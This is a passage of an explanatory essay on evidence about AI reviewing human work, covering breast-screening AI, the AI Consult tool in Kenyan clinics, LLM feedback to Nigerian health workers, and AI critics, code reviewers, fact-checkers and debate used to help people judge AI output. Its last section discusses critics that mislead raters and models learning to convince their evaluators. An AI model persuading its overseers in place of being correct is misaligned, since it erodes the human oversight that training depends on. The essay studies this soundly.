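| Per 1,000 women | PRAIM's safety net | Blinded third reader |
|---|---|---|
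| Scans the AI flagged | 15 | 80 |
| Conference discussions after an AI flag alone | About 4 | 56 |
| Recalls from those discussions | 2 | 10 |
| Cancers found | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Much of the difference comes from the thresholds, since the third reader flagged five times as many scans. PRAIM's radiologists also rejected many alerts before they reached a conference, which nobody could do in the third-reader study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI systems and the last figure in the table is based on only 10 cancers.

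A benefit of keeping the readings apart is that the AI and the radiologists can make different mistakes. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a low-risk type. The 13 cancers that the AI missed and a radiologist found included four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive. The radiologists' misses overlapped more than they would have by chance. The average radiologist missed 23.5% of the cancers, so two radiologists with unrelated misses would both have missed about 5.5% (0.235 × 0.235). The actual figure was 8.7%. These percentages leave out cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed, which nobody has counted.

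The AI still influences decisions in this design, but later, because the members of the conference could see its output. They don't seem to have simply followed it, since they recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 49% of those whom a radiologist had flagged. The study counted the women they didn't recall as free of cancer without further tests, so some of these decisions may have been wrong, as with PRAIM's rejected alerts.

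Radiologists can also relax because they know an AI will check their work, even when its output is hidden. Lehnen and colleagues couldn't measure this because they had no comparison group of radiologists who read without an AI checking their work.

Gommers summarises two other studies of AI as an extra reader. In Sweden, the extra reader increased cancer detection by nearly 7%, with 46% more consensus discussions and 5% more recalls. In Hungary, it increased detection by almost 5% but more than doubled the number of cases that needed another opinion. Gommers concludes that the extra work isn't worth it, especially where radiologists are scarce, and favours replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI. In the Swedish study, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. This design saves work, and the remaining radiologist can still read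 independently, without seeing the AI's output.

### Checking after the report

An AI can also compare the report with the image after the radiologist has finished writing, so it can't influence the original reading. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, evaluated this on 25,104 chest X-rays at two centres and found clinically relevant misses in about 0.1% of them. When misses are that rare, most alerts will be false alarms even if the checker is fairly accurate. If it caught every miss but also flagged 5% of sound reports, someone would have to review about 51 flagged reports in every 1,000 to find one real miss.

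How often an AI wrongly disagrees with a radiologist depends heavily on what it is looking for. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546. A chest specialist reviewed the discrepancies and agreed with the original report in all but two scans. Nodules leave a lot of room for disagreement because the AI and the radiologist can differ on their number, size and location as well as their presence.

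Checking for a blood clot in the lung, which is either there or not, was much more efficient. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, researchers ran an AI on 1,534 heart scans and used language software to search the reports for mentions of a clot. The results differed on 17 scans. A second reading confirmed a clot in 12 of them, but two of those were already in the reports and the language software had not detected them. The radiologists had therefore missed 10 of the 22 clots, and finding those 10 took only 17 extra readings.

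Hospitals can run an AI silently to measure the burden of false alarms before it disrupts anyone's work. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a British site that did this with nearly 10,000 screening mammograms. The AI flagged 1,135 that no radiologist had, and experts at the site concluded that it wasn't yet accurate enough for the national programme.

Once the alerts are in use, someone has to review them, and that person may be steered even if the first reader wasn't. In the Hungarian programme, a single radiologist reviewed the scans that only the AI had flagged, whereas Lehnen's design used a panel of three. A reviewer who starts from the AI's finding is in much the same position as a radiologist who sees its marks from the start. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist read after the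 AI and corrected 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those about tiny ones, and only 21% of those about harmless masses.

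## What happened when AI checked clinicians' draft plans in real clinics?

An AI that checks plans in a primary-care clinic usually has only what the clinician has typed, so it can't flag a symptom that the clinician overlooked or didn't write down. A mammography AI, by contrast, analyzes the same image as the radiologist. Researchers have tested plan-checking tools with real patients in Kenya and Nigeria, and the results depended heavily on whether the people judging the plans had met the patients.

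### Flags with advice attached

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised year and often has no senior colleague to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the officers' work. An earlier version waited for clinicians to press a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. Since January 2025, the tool has run in the background. It checks the record at five points, when the clinician finishes entering the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medication. Each time, it reads what the clinician has entered so far and returns one of three colours:

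| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on |

Each colour comes with a reason and a suggested action, so AI Consult gives advice as well as flags. For a baby with diarrhoea, a yellow alert flagged that the record lacked the frequency and quantity of the loose stools and prompted the clinician to add them, which is close to only flagging an omission. For a two-year-old with a low blood count, a red alert flagged that the diagnosis left out anaemia, then suggested possible causes and further tests. For a toddler with a stomach infection, a red alert plainly recommended stopping an antibiotic. Even a green tick can include advice, as it did for a teenager with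 a throat infection, where it endorsed the diagnosis and suggested penicillin or amoxicillin.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an alert that helped catch a baby's heart defect. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Because his heart rate was high, the tool showed a yellow alert with advice to check his heart. Njeri listened, heard a whoosh, and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. The alert directed her attention to his heart, but she found the evidence herself. She considers about half of the tool's advice helpful and the rest seldom wrong.

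Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. Checking earlier avoids this, but the AI then comments on the symptoms and tests before the clinician writes a diagnosis. A radiologist using PRAIM's safety net finishes the entire reading before any alert appears. A clinician using AI Consult instead records a series of small drafts, and all but the first may reflect the AI's earlier comments.

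### Fewer errors on paper

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics from January to April. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

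The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. Given the 13% reduction, this implies that the raters saw treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that such high error rates, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the reported benefit. The raters also often disagreed with one another. Pairs of physicians scored 0.22 for agreement on whether a treatment plan contained an error, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

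How much the tool helped also depended on how Penda managed it. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. Clinicians who could see the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as those who couldn't. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, and had respected colleagues coach clinicians. It also sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved red alerts and their rank among their peers. The AI group's rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%.

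Clinicians could still dismiss any alert, but each dismissal now counted against them in the rankings. A clinician who drops an antibiotic to improve a score, rather than because the alert gives a good reason, has been steered, even if the patient is better off without the drug. The study can't show which motive led clinicians to drop antibiotics, or separate the effect of the rankings from that of the faster software.

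Clinicians also seem to have learned to avoid alerts. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the AI's first comment on at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. In the other group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. First alerts about symptoms and examinations also became less common, so early corrections that improved later plans in the same visit don't fully explain the drop.

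But clinicians may partly have learned what to type to keep the AI from flagging their plans. By the end of the study, their notes had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the extra text probably reflects more careful questions and examinations, and some may only record what clinicians were already doing. Switching the tool off for a few weeks would show whether the improvement lasts, though reviewers would need to judge more than the notes.

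Treatment errors were more common in plans that the AI rated worse. Physicians found them in 68% of the plans whose final rating was red and 54% of those rated yellow, but also in 34% of those rated green. Errors in the choice of tests were about equally common whatever the colour. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting to see whether an alert was coming. Clinicians who treat the tick as an all-clear may stop looking for the errors that remain, but the study didn't measure whether they did.

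Individual cases can show benefits that don't appear in averages. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The AI had logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician wasn't shown them. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after several red alerts that the clinician may never have seen, because the pop-ups didn't yet appear reliably. Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable.

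### More failures, but a lower odds ratio

Penda's clinics then took part in a randomised trial to test whether AI Consult benefits patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and six Kenyan family physicians decided whether treatment had failed, without knowing which group a patient was in. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or a death.

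The same panel rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08).

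The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. This can happen because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups of clinicians saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because its patients are sicker, the AI group will have more failures overall even if the tool helps at both clinics. The numbers of patients in this table are real, but the numbers of failures are invented:

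| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 44 of 1,088 (4.0%) | 20 of 401 (5.0%) |
| Pipeline | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 12 of 585 (2.1%) |
| Both together | 45 of 1,178 (3.8%) | 32 of 986 (3.2%) |

Fewer patients fail treatment with AI at each clinic, but more fail in total, because most of the AI group's patients come from the clinic with more failures. The adjusted analysis corrects for this by comparing patients within clinics. In the trial itself, the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, so readers may not realise that the AI group had slightly more failures in total.

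The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. From the results, they estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

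Better plans might not change outcomes much, because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, gives this explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Or the plans may have improved less than the ratings suggest. None of the specific decisions the trial checked clearly improved. Among patients with a fever, for example, clinicians used antibiotics correctly for 42% with AI and 46% without it. With AI, they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% without it. Both differences could be due to chance, and the fever comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

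### When clinicians don't take the advice

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and the clinicians' responses. It considered the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

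The panel judged 716 choices unjustified, but clinicians fully rejected the AI's advice only 232 times and fully accepted it 195 times. So in at least 289 of the unjustified choices (716 − 232 − 195), clinicians had partly followed the advice. A clinician might add a missing diagnosis but not order the test that should go with it. If the panel was right, the main problem was under-reliance, and clinicians' freedom to refuse advice led them to pass up many good suggestions.

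But the panel was judging from the record. A clinician may have rejected the advice for a good reason that wasn't in the notes, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. The AI can also fail to account for a reason that is in the notes. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

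An earlier review by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found more harmful advice. It covered 1,469 records from Penda's clinics from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to request the AI's comments. Physicians identified actively harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%, even though the advice nearly always agreed with local guidelines. Ignoring the AI protects patients from its bad advice but also denies them the benefit of its good advice, so clinicians need to choose carefully which advice to follow.

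### Two plans for every patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested that selection more directly with 21 community health workers in Kano, Nigeria, who had three years of training. Each worker saw a patient, wrote a plan, received comments from a language model and wrote a revised plan. The researchers recorded both plans and had a physician examine the same patient. They had trained the workers to treat the comments as possibly wrong and to adopt only advice they agreed with.

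The patient then saw a physician, who made an independent plan and provided the treatment. Later, the physician compared the worker's two plans in random order, without being told which one came after the AI feedback. The study covered 660 patients, but the physicians' ratings come from about 450 of them because a software error initially showed the plans in the same order every time. The study had no comparison group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the changes may have come from taking a second look.

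The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care. They reported an AI error in 0.5% of visits, though reporting one required a written explanation. In a survey at the end, 56% of respondents agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

The physicians saw much less improvement. They found an error in about 64% of the draft plans and 63% of the revised ones. Plans that omitted a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, and plans that omitted care instructions fell from 41% to 39%. But useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients, and diagnoses did not improve.

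Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't rely on anyone's opinion. After AI feedback, workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive. In the case that would have been positive, the AI had soundly advised making sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker chose to remove the test but keep the malaria drug, which made the plan worse.

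### Choosing among the suggestions

To find out why so many changes did so little good, Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, classify each suggestion by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. The AI made 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% pointed towards the physician's plan, 35% pointed away from it and 12% did neither. Workers followed about a third of them. The table shows the number of suggestions per 100 patients, calculated from the study's averages:

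| Subject of the suggestion | Towards the physician's plan | Followed | Away from it | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 49 | 25 (52%) | 43 | 15 (35%) |
| Laboratory tests | 37 | 18 (48%) | 49 | 22 (45%) |
| Advice to the patient | 36 | 12 (34%) | 16 | 2 (11%) |
| Symptoms and examination | 73 | 18 (24%) | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| All suggestions | 198 | 74 (37%) | 132 | 44 (34%) |

Overall, the workers followed 37% of the suggestions that pointed towards the physician's plan and 34% of those that pointed away from it. Their *d′* was about 0.1, so they could barely distinguish them. They did better on prescriptions, with a *d′* of about 0.43, and better still on advice to patients. They were close to chance on tests, where most of the AI's suggestions pointed away from the physician's plan. This helps explain the extra negative results.

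The workers did better on tests and prescriptions by choosing which AI suggestions to follow than they would have by following all of them, but they did worse on advice to patients. If they had followed every suggestion about tests, 37 changes per 100 patients would have moved their plans closer to the physician's and 49 would have moved them further away, a net loss of 12. Their own choices led to a net loss of only about 4. For prescriptions, their choices led to a net gain of about 10 changes per 100 patients, compared with about 6 if they had followed every suggestion. For advice to patients, following every suggestion would have led to a net gain of about 20, twice what the workers achieved. These totals count every suggestion equally, although a missing antibiotic can matter far more than a missing reminder to drink fluids.

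Leaving the final decision to clinicians therefore helped somewhat in Nigeria, but it was a weak safeguard because clinicians need much the same knowledge to judge a suggestion as to write the plan.

The Kenyan panel would have wanted clinicians to follow the AI much more often, and Penda's rankings encourage this. If red alerts are as good as the panel thought, that pressure probably helps. In Kano, the same pressure would have led to more unnecessary tests. The tools, patients and standards of judgement differed between the two countries, so neither result settles how much advice clinicians elsewhere should accept. A hospital needs to know how good an AI's advice is for its own patients before it ranks clinicians by how often they follow it, and reviewing the notes may not be a reliable way to find out.

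### Reading the notes or seeing the patient

Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving the plans for 59 patients to academic physicians who had never met them. Two reviewers assessed each patient's plans. They had the test results and the treating physician's notes, and they didn't know which plan had come after AI feedback. The researchers chose patients whose draft plans the treating physicians had rated as especially harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings. These approximate figures are therefore not typical of the whole study, but they do compare two kinds of judge on the same cases:

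| | Reviewers who read the notes | Physicians who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Found an error in the draft plan | 63% | 93% |
| Found an error in the revised plan | 48% | 90% |
| Considered the draft less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Considered the revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The reviewers clearly preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients had no clear preference. If the study had used only the reviewers, the AI would have appeared to improve care considerably.

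Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted workers to do more about it, and the reviewers gave more credit for this than the treating physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the treating physicians had seen the patients, and may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Deciding which group was right would require following the patients for much longer.

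Reviews of notes also have a more general limit. A reviewer who has only the clinician's notes can check whether the diagnosis and treatment fit the recorded symptoms, but not whether the clinician recorded the right symptoms. If a clinician misses a heart murmur, a plan for treating a cold can look sound. The AI works from the same text, so it is good at fixing the problems such a reviewer can see, including gaps and contradictions. Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about using language models as raters. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings but by 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The difference may be because clinicians had learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

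Missing information also limits the AI's own advice. Abaluck and colleagues regenerated the feedback using the physicians' descriptions of symptoms and examinations instead of the health workers'. The AI's suggestions about tests improved, with about 10 more per 100 patients pointing towards the physician's plan and 7 fewer pointing away. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that pointed away from the physician's plan, so incomplete notes were only part of the problem.

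In both Kenyan studies, the favourable ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans came from people who read records. The ratings are good evidence that AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote. The plans probably improved too, since a patient doesn't receive an unnecessary antibiotic once it is removed from the record. But the ratings don't measure how often the tool led clinicians to discover something new about a patient, as Njeri did when she listened to the baby's heart. Measuring that would require a second clinician to examine the same patients, as in Kano.

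## Do AI critiques help people judge AI output, or persuade them?

In the Kenyan clinics, an AI checked plans that people had written. AI developers also need help when people check an AI's answers, because they train language models partly on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. If raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, training can reward answers that contain it. Developers therefore train critique models, which point out flaws and leave the rating to the person. But a rater who believes a false critique passes the critic's mistake on to the model in training.

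### A critic trained by imitation

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea at OpenAI on summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a model described the setting of a story about a hard-working king as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, because the king is Steve from Minecraft.

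People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then criticised the model's own summaries, judged whether each contained a flaw, and rewrote some of them. Finally, they judged whether the model's critiques were helpful. One model learned all these tasks, so it criticised the kind of summaries it wrote.

In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Those with help saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could copy any of them into their list with a click. They found about 50% more flaws, mostly minor ones, and edited only 15% of the critiques they copied.

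A longer list could just mean that people had accepted false criticisms. To check, Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and later judge which criticisms of their own summaries were valid. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
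| Criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The model helped people find real flaws. Their lists of criticisms were about as accurate as before but longer, so they also contained about 70% more invalid ones.

People also rated the model's ordinary summaries lower when they had its critiques, with the average falling from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. (At ICLR, by contrast, AI comments changed the text of reviews but hardly changed the scores.) The lower ratings may have been more accurate, but we can't tell because nobody knew the summaries' true quality. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a good critique of a poor one. Their model also had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect. Testing the critiques on summaries known to be good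 would have shown how much they lowered ratings without good reason.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could detect flaws that it didn't explain. They compared two ways of choosing between two summaries of the same text. In the first, the model picked the summary it rated as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, and the choice depended on how serious a person judged the valid criticisms to be. The first method picked better summaries, so the model's ratings must have drawn on something missing from its critiques. The gap was no smaller in larger models, although critiques did better than ratings on arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions.

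The model might have detected the style of a careless writer, which helps to predict quality but isn't a flaw anyone can point to, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model left out specific mistakes it had found. Either way, a rater who sees no serious criticism can't conclude that the model would rate the answer highly.

### Bugs planted by hand

Two years later, another OpenAI team built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Raters can't tell whether a critique has missed a bug if they haven't noticed the bug themselves, so to create training data, the team paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate lists. The contractor changed it to create several references to a single list, so that editing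 one would alter them all.

The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description. A reward model learned to predict such rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. When reviewing a program, the system produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

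reward score + *k* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which are more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include trivial or invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

The contractors compared with CriticGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to the contractor's 63% of the time. Contractors working alone overlooked the most problems but invented the fewest. When they edited CriticGPT's critique instead, the result was about as thorough as the original and contained fewer trivial or invented problems, though still more than contractors produced alone. They often deleted the model's comments and seldom added new ones,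 so they filtered out some false alarms but accepted others, and left most of the searching to the model.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second rater judged the answer after seeing the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When second raters judged "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

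CriticGPT probably found real mistakes that the first raters had missed. But the 24% comes only from answers where it reported a problem, and these may have been worse than average. The second raters had also just read an argument against the answer. Showing the same answers to other raters without the critiques would have separated the effect of the critiques from the effect of selecting those answers.

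McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones. If a critic misleads every rater in the same way, training can reinforce the error. This adds to the wider problem of models learning to convince their evaluators. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, so they couldn't tell whether finding more bugs leads to better models.

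### From the laboratory to everyday code review

OpenAI has since built a code reviewer for everyday use, which can search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that it checks every proposed change inside the company and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 a day elsewhere. They deliberately gave up some detection to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high value of

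*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making only if it is at least 31% likely to be correct. A reviewer that followed this rule would not mention a bug it considered 30% likely, so it could have several reasonable suspicions and still return a clean review. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They have nevertheless seen fewer changes that later needed bug fixes, though they describe no comparison group.

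Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure measures acceptance, and people can accept a comment that is wrong or trivial. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also often helps make the change, so some changes may involve little human judgement.

Some false alarms are easy to spot. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that a simple AI reviewer reported syntax errors that didn't exist and suggested error handling for functions that already had it. Other comments are harder to judge. Three expert developers labelled 60 AI reviews for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The AI that wrote those reviews, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, caught 46% of high-severity defects and 27% of medium-severity ones, so the lack of a comment was weak evidence that code was sound.

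Even good comments can narrow a person's search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems. The developers worked alone, started from a ChatGPT review, or started from a supposedly AI-written review that listed every planted problem.

Developers given a code review by ChatGPT kept 89% of the problems it raised. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. They looked mainly at the lines ChatGPT had mentioned, whereas developers working alone commented on widely varying parts of the code. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, and newer models would probably find more problems. But developers narrowed their search in the same way when given a complete review, so a better model wouldn't prevent this.

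Developers would search more widely for problems if they started without the AI's review, but those in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) generally preferred to start with it. They worked at a Swedish company and tried one tool that showed its review at the start and another that waited for questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

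### Evidence without the verdict

Critiques combine evidence with an argument about what it means. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters judged 75.1% correctly.

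The fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. People could therefore still improve on the AI here, and the researchers tested nine kinds of help on these sentences, with different raters for each. This table shows individual raters' accuracy for some of them:

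| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two full analyses with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The full analysis helped raters most when it was right and reduced their accuracy when it was wrong, even though they saw several on-screen warnings that it could mislead them. A wrong verdict didn't significantly reduce accuracy when shown by itself, but it did when shown with a confidence score or with reasoning. The support for a verdict may therefore persuade people as much as the verdict itself.

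Quotations alone were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. This result is promising but not conclusive, because with nine kinds of help to test, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. Jain and colleagues note that the quotations may have been sound even when the AI's verdict was wrong, since the AI can find good evidence and misread it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people resist misleading evidence.

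Practice also changed the results. The researchers reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set of sentences by using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and a vote of raters with quotations when it was low. The same method reached 89.3% with unaided raters from the first round and 90.3% with unaided raters from the last round, who had more practice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. By the last round, quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full analysis with a confidence score made raters less accurate than they were without help.

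In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they have both an AI's verdict and the evidence. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with the AI's verdict, its confidence, and two source documents they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

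They used right verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time. That gives a *d′* of about 1.0, compared with about 0.1 for the health workers choosing among AI suggestions in Kano. The tasks are very different, though, and choosing more research doesn't require knowing the right answer. Since everyone had the documents, we also can't tell from this experiment how much the documents helped.

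The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. But they reduced checking. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. These results don't contradict Jain and colleagues, who compared full analyses with no AI help. Everyone in Warren's experiment saw a verdict, so any influence the verdict had would affect all three groups.

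Warren and colleagues originally asked people whether each claim was true. In the first three trial sessions, people often focused on the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to make people engage with the AI. For a tool meant to protect independent judgement, people's focus on the documents might have been the better result.

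### Two critics who disagree

Another way to limit a critic's influence is to give it an opponent. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater tries to steer the judge, but its opponent can expose false or misleading arguments. The proposal depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend.

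Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after an exchange with AIs that had access to relevant sources. In some sessions two AIs debated, and in others a single AI argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was therefore wrong about half the time.

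Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The switch rates show where the difference came from:

| Confidence in the first answer | Harmful switch rate: debate | Harmful switch rate: single adviser | Helpful switch rate: debate | Helpful switch rate: single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 41% | 62% | 54% |
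| Moderate | 20% | 36% | 50% | 47% |
| Strong | 13% | 27% | 33% | 42% |

Debate cut harmful switches by roughly half or more. The differences in helpful switches were small enough to be due to chance. Having an opponent therefore seems to have helped people keep their right answers without much changing how often they corrected wrong ones.

One-sided arguments were persuasive even when they were false. When the single adviser contradicted a judge, 75% of the judges who were wrong switched to the right answer, but 51% of those who were right gave up the right answer.

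But an adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to outperform. At the rates Rahman and colleagues observed, a single adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match the debate's 70% accuracy, and a more reliable one would exceed it, assuming people responded to it in the same way. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, which is the situation its inventors had in mind.

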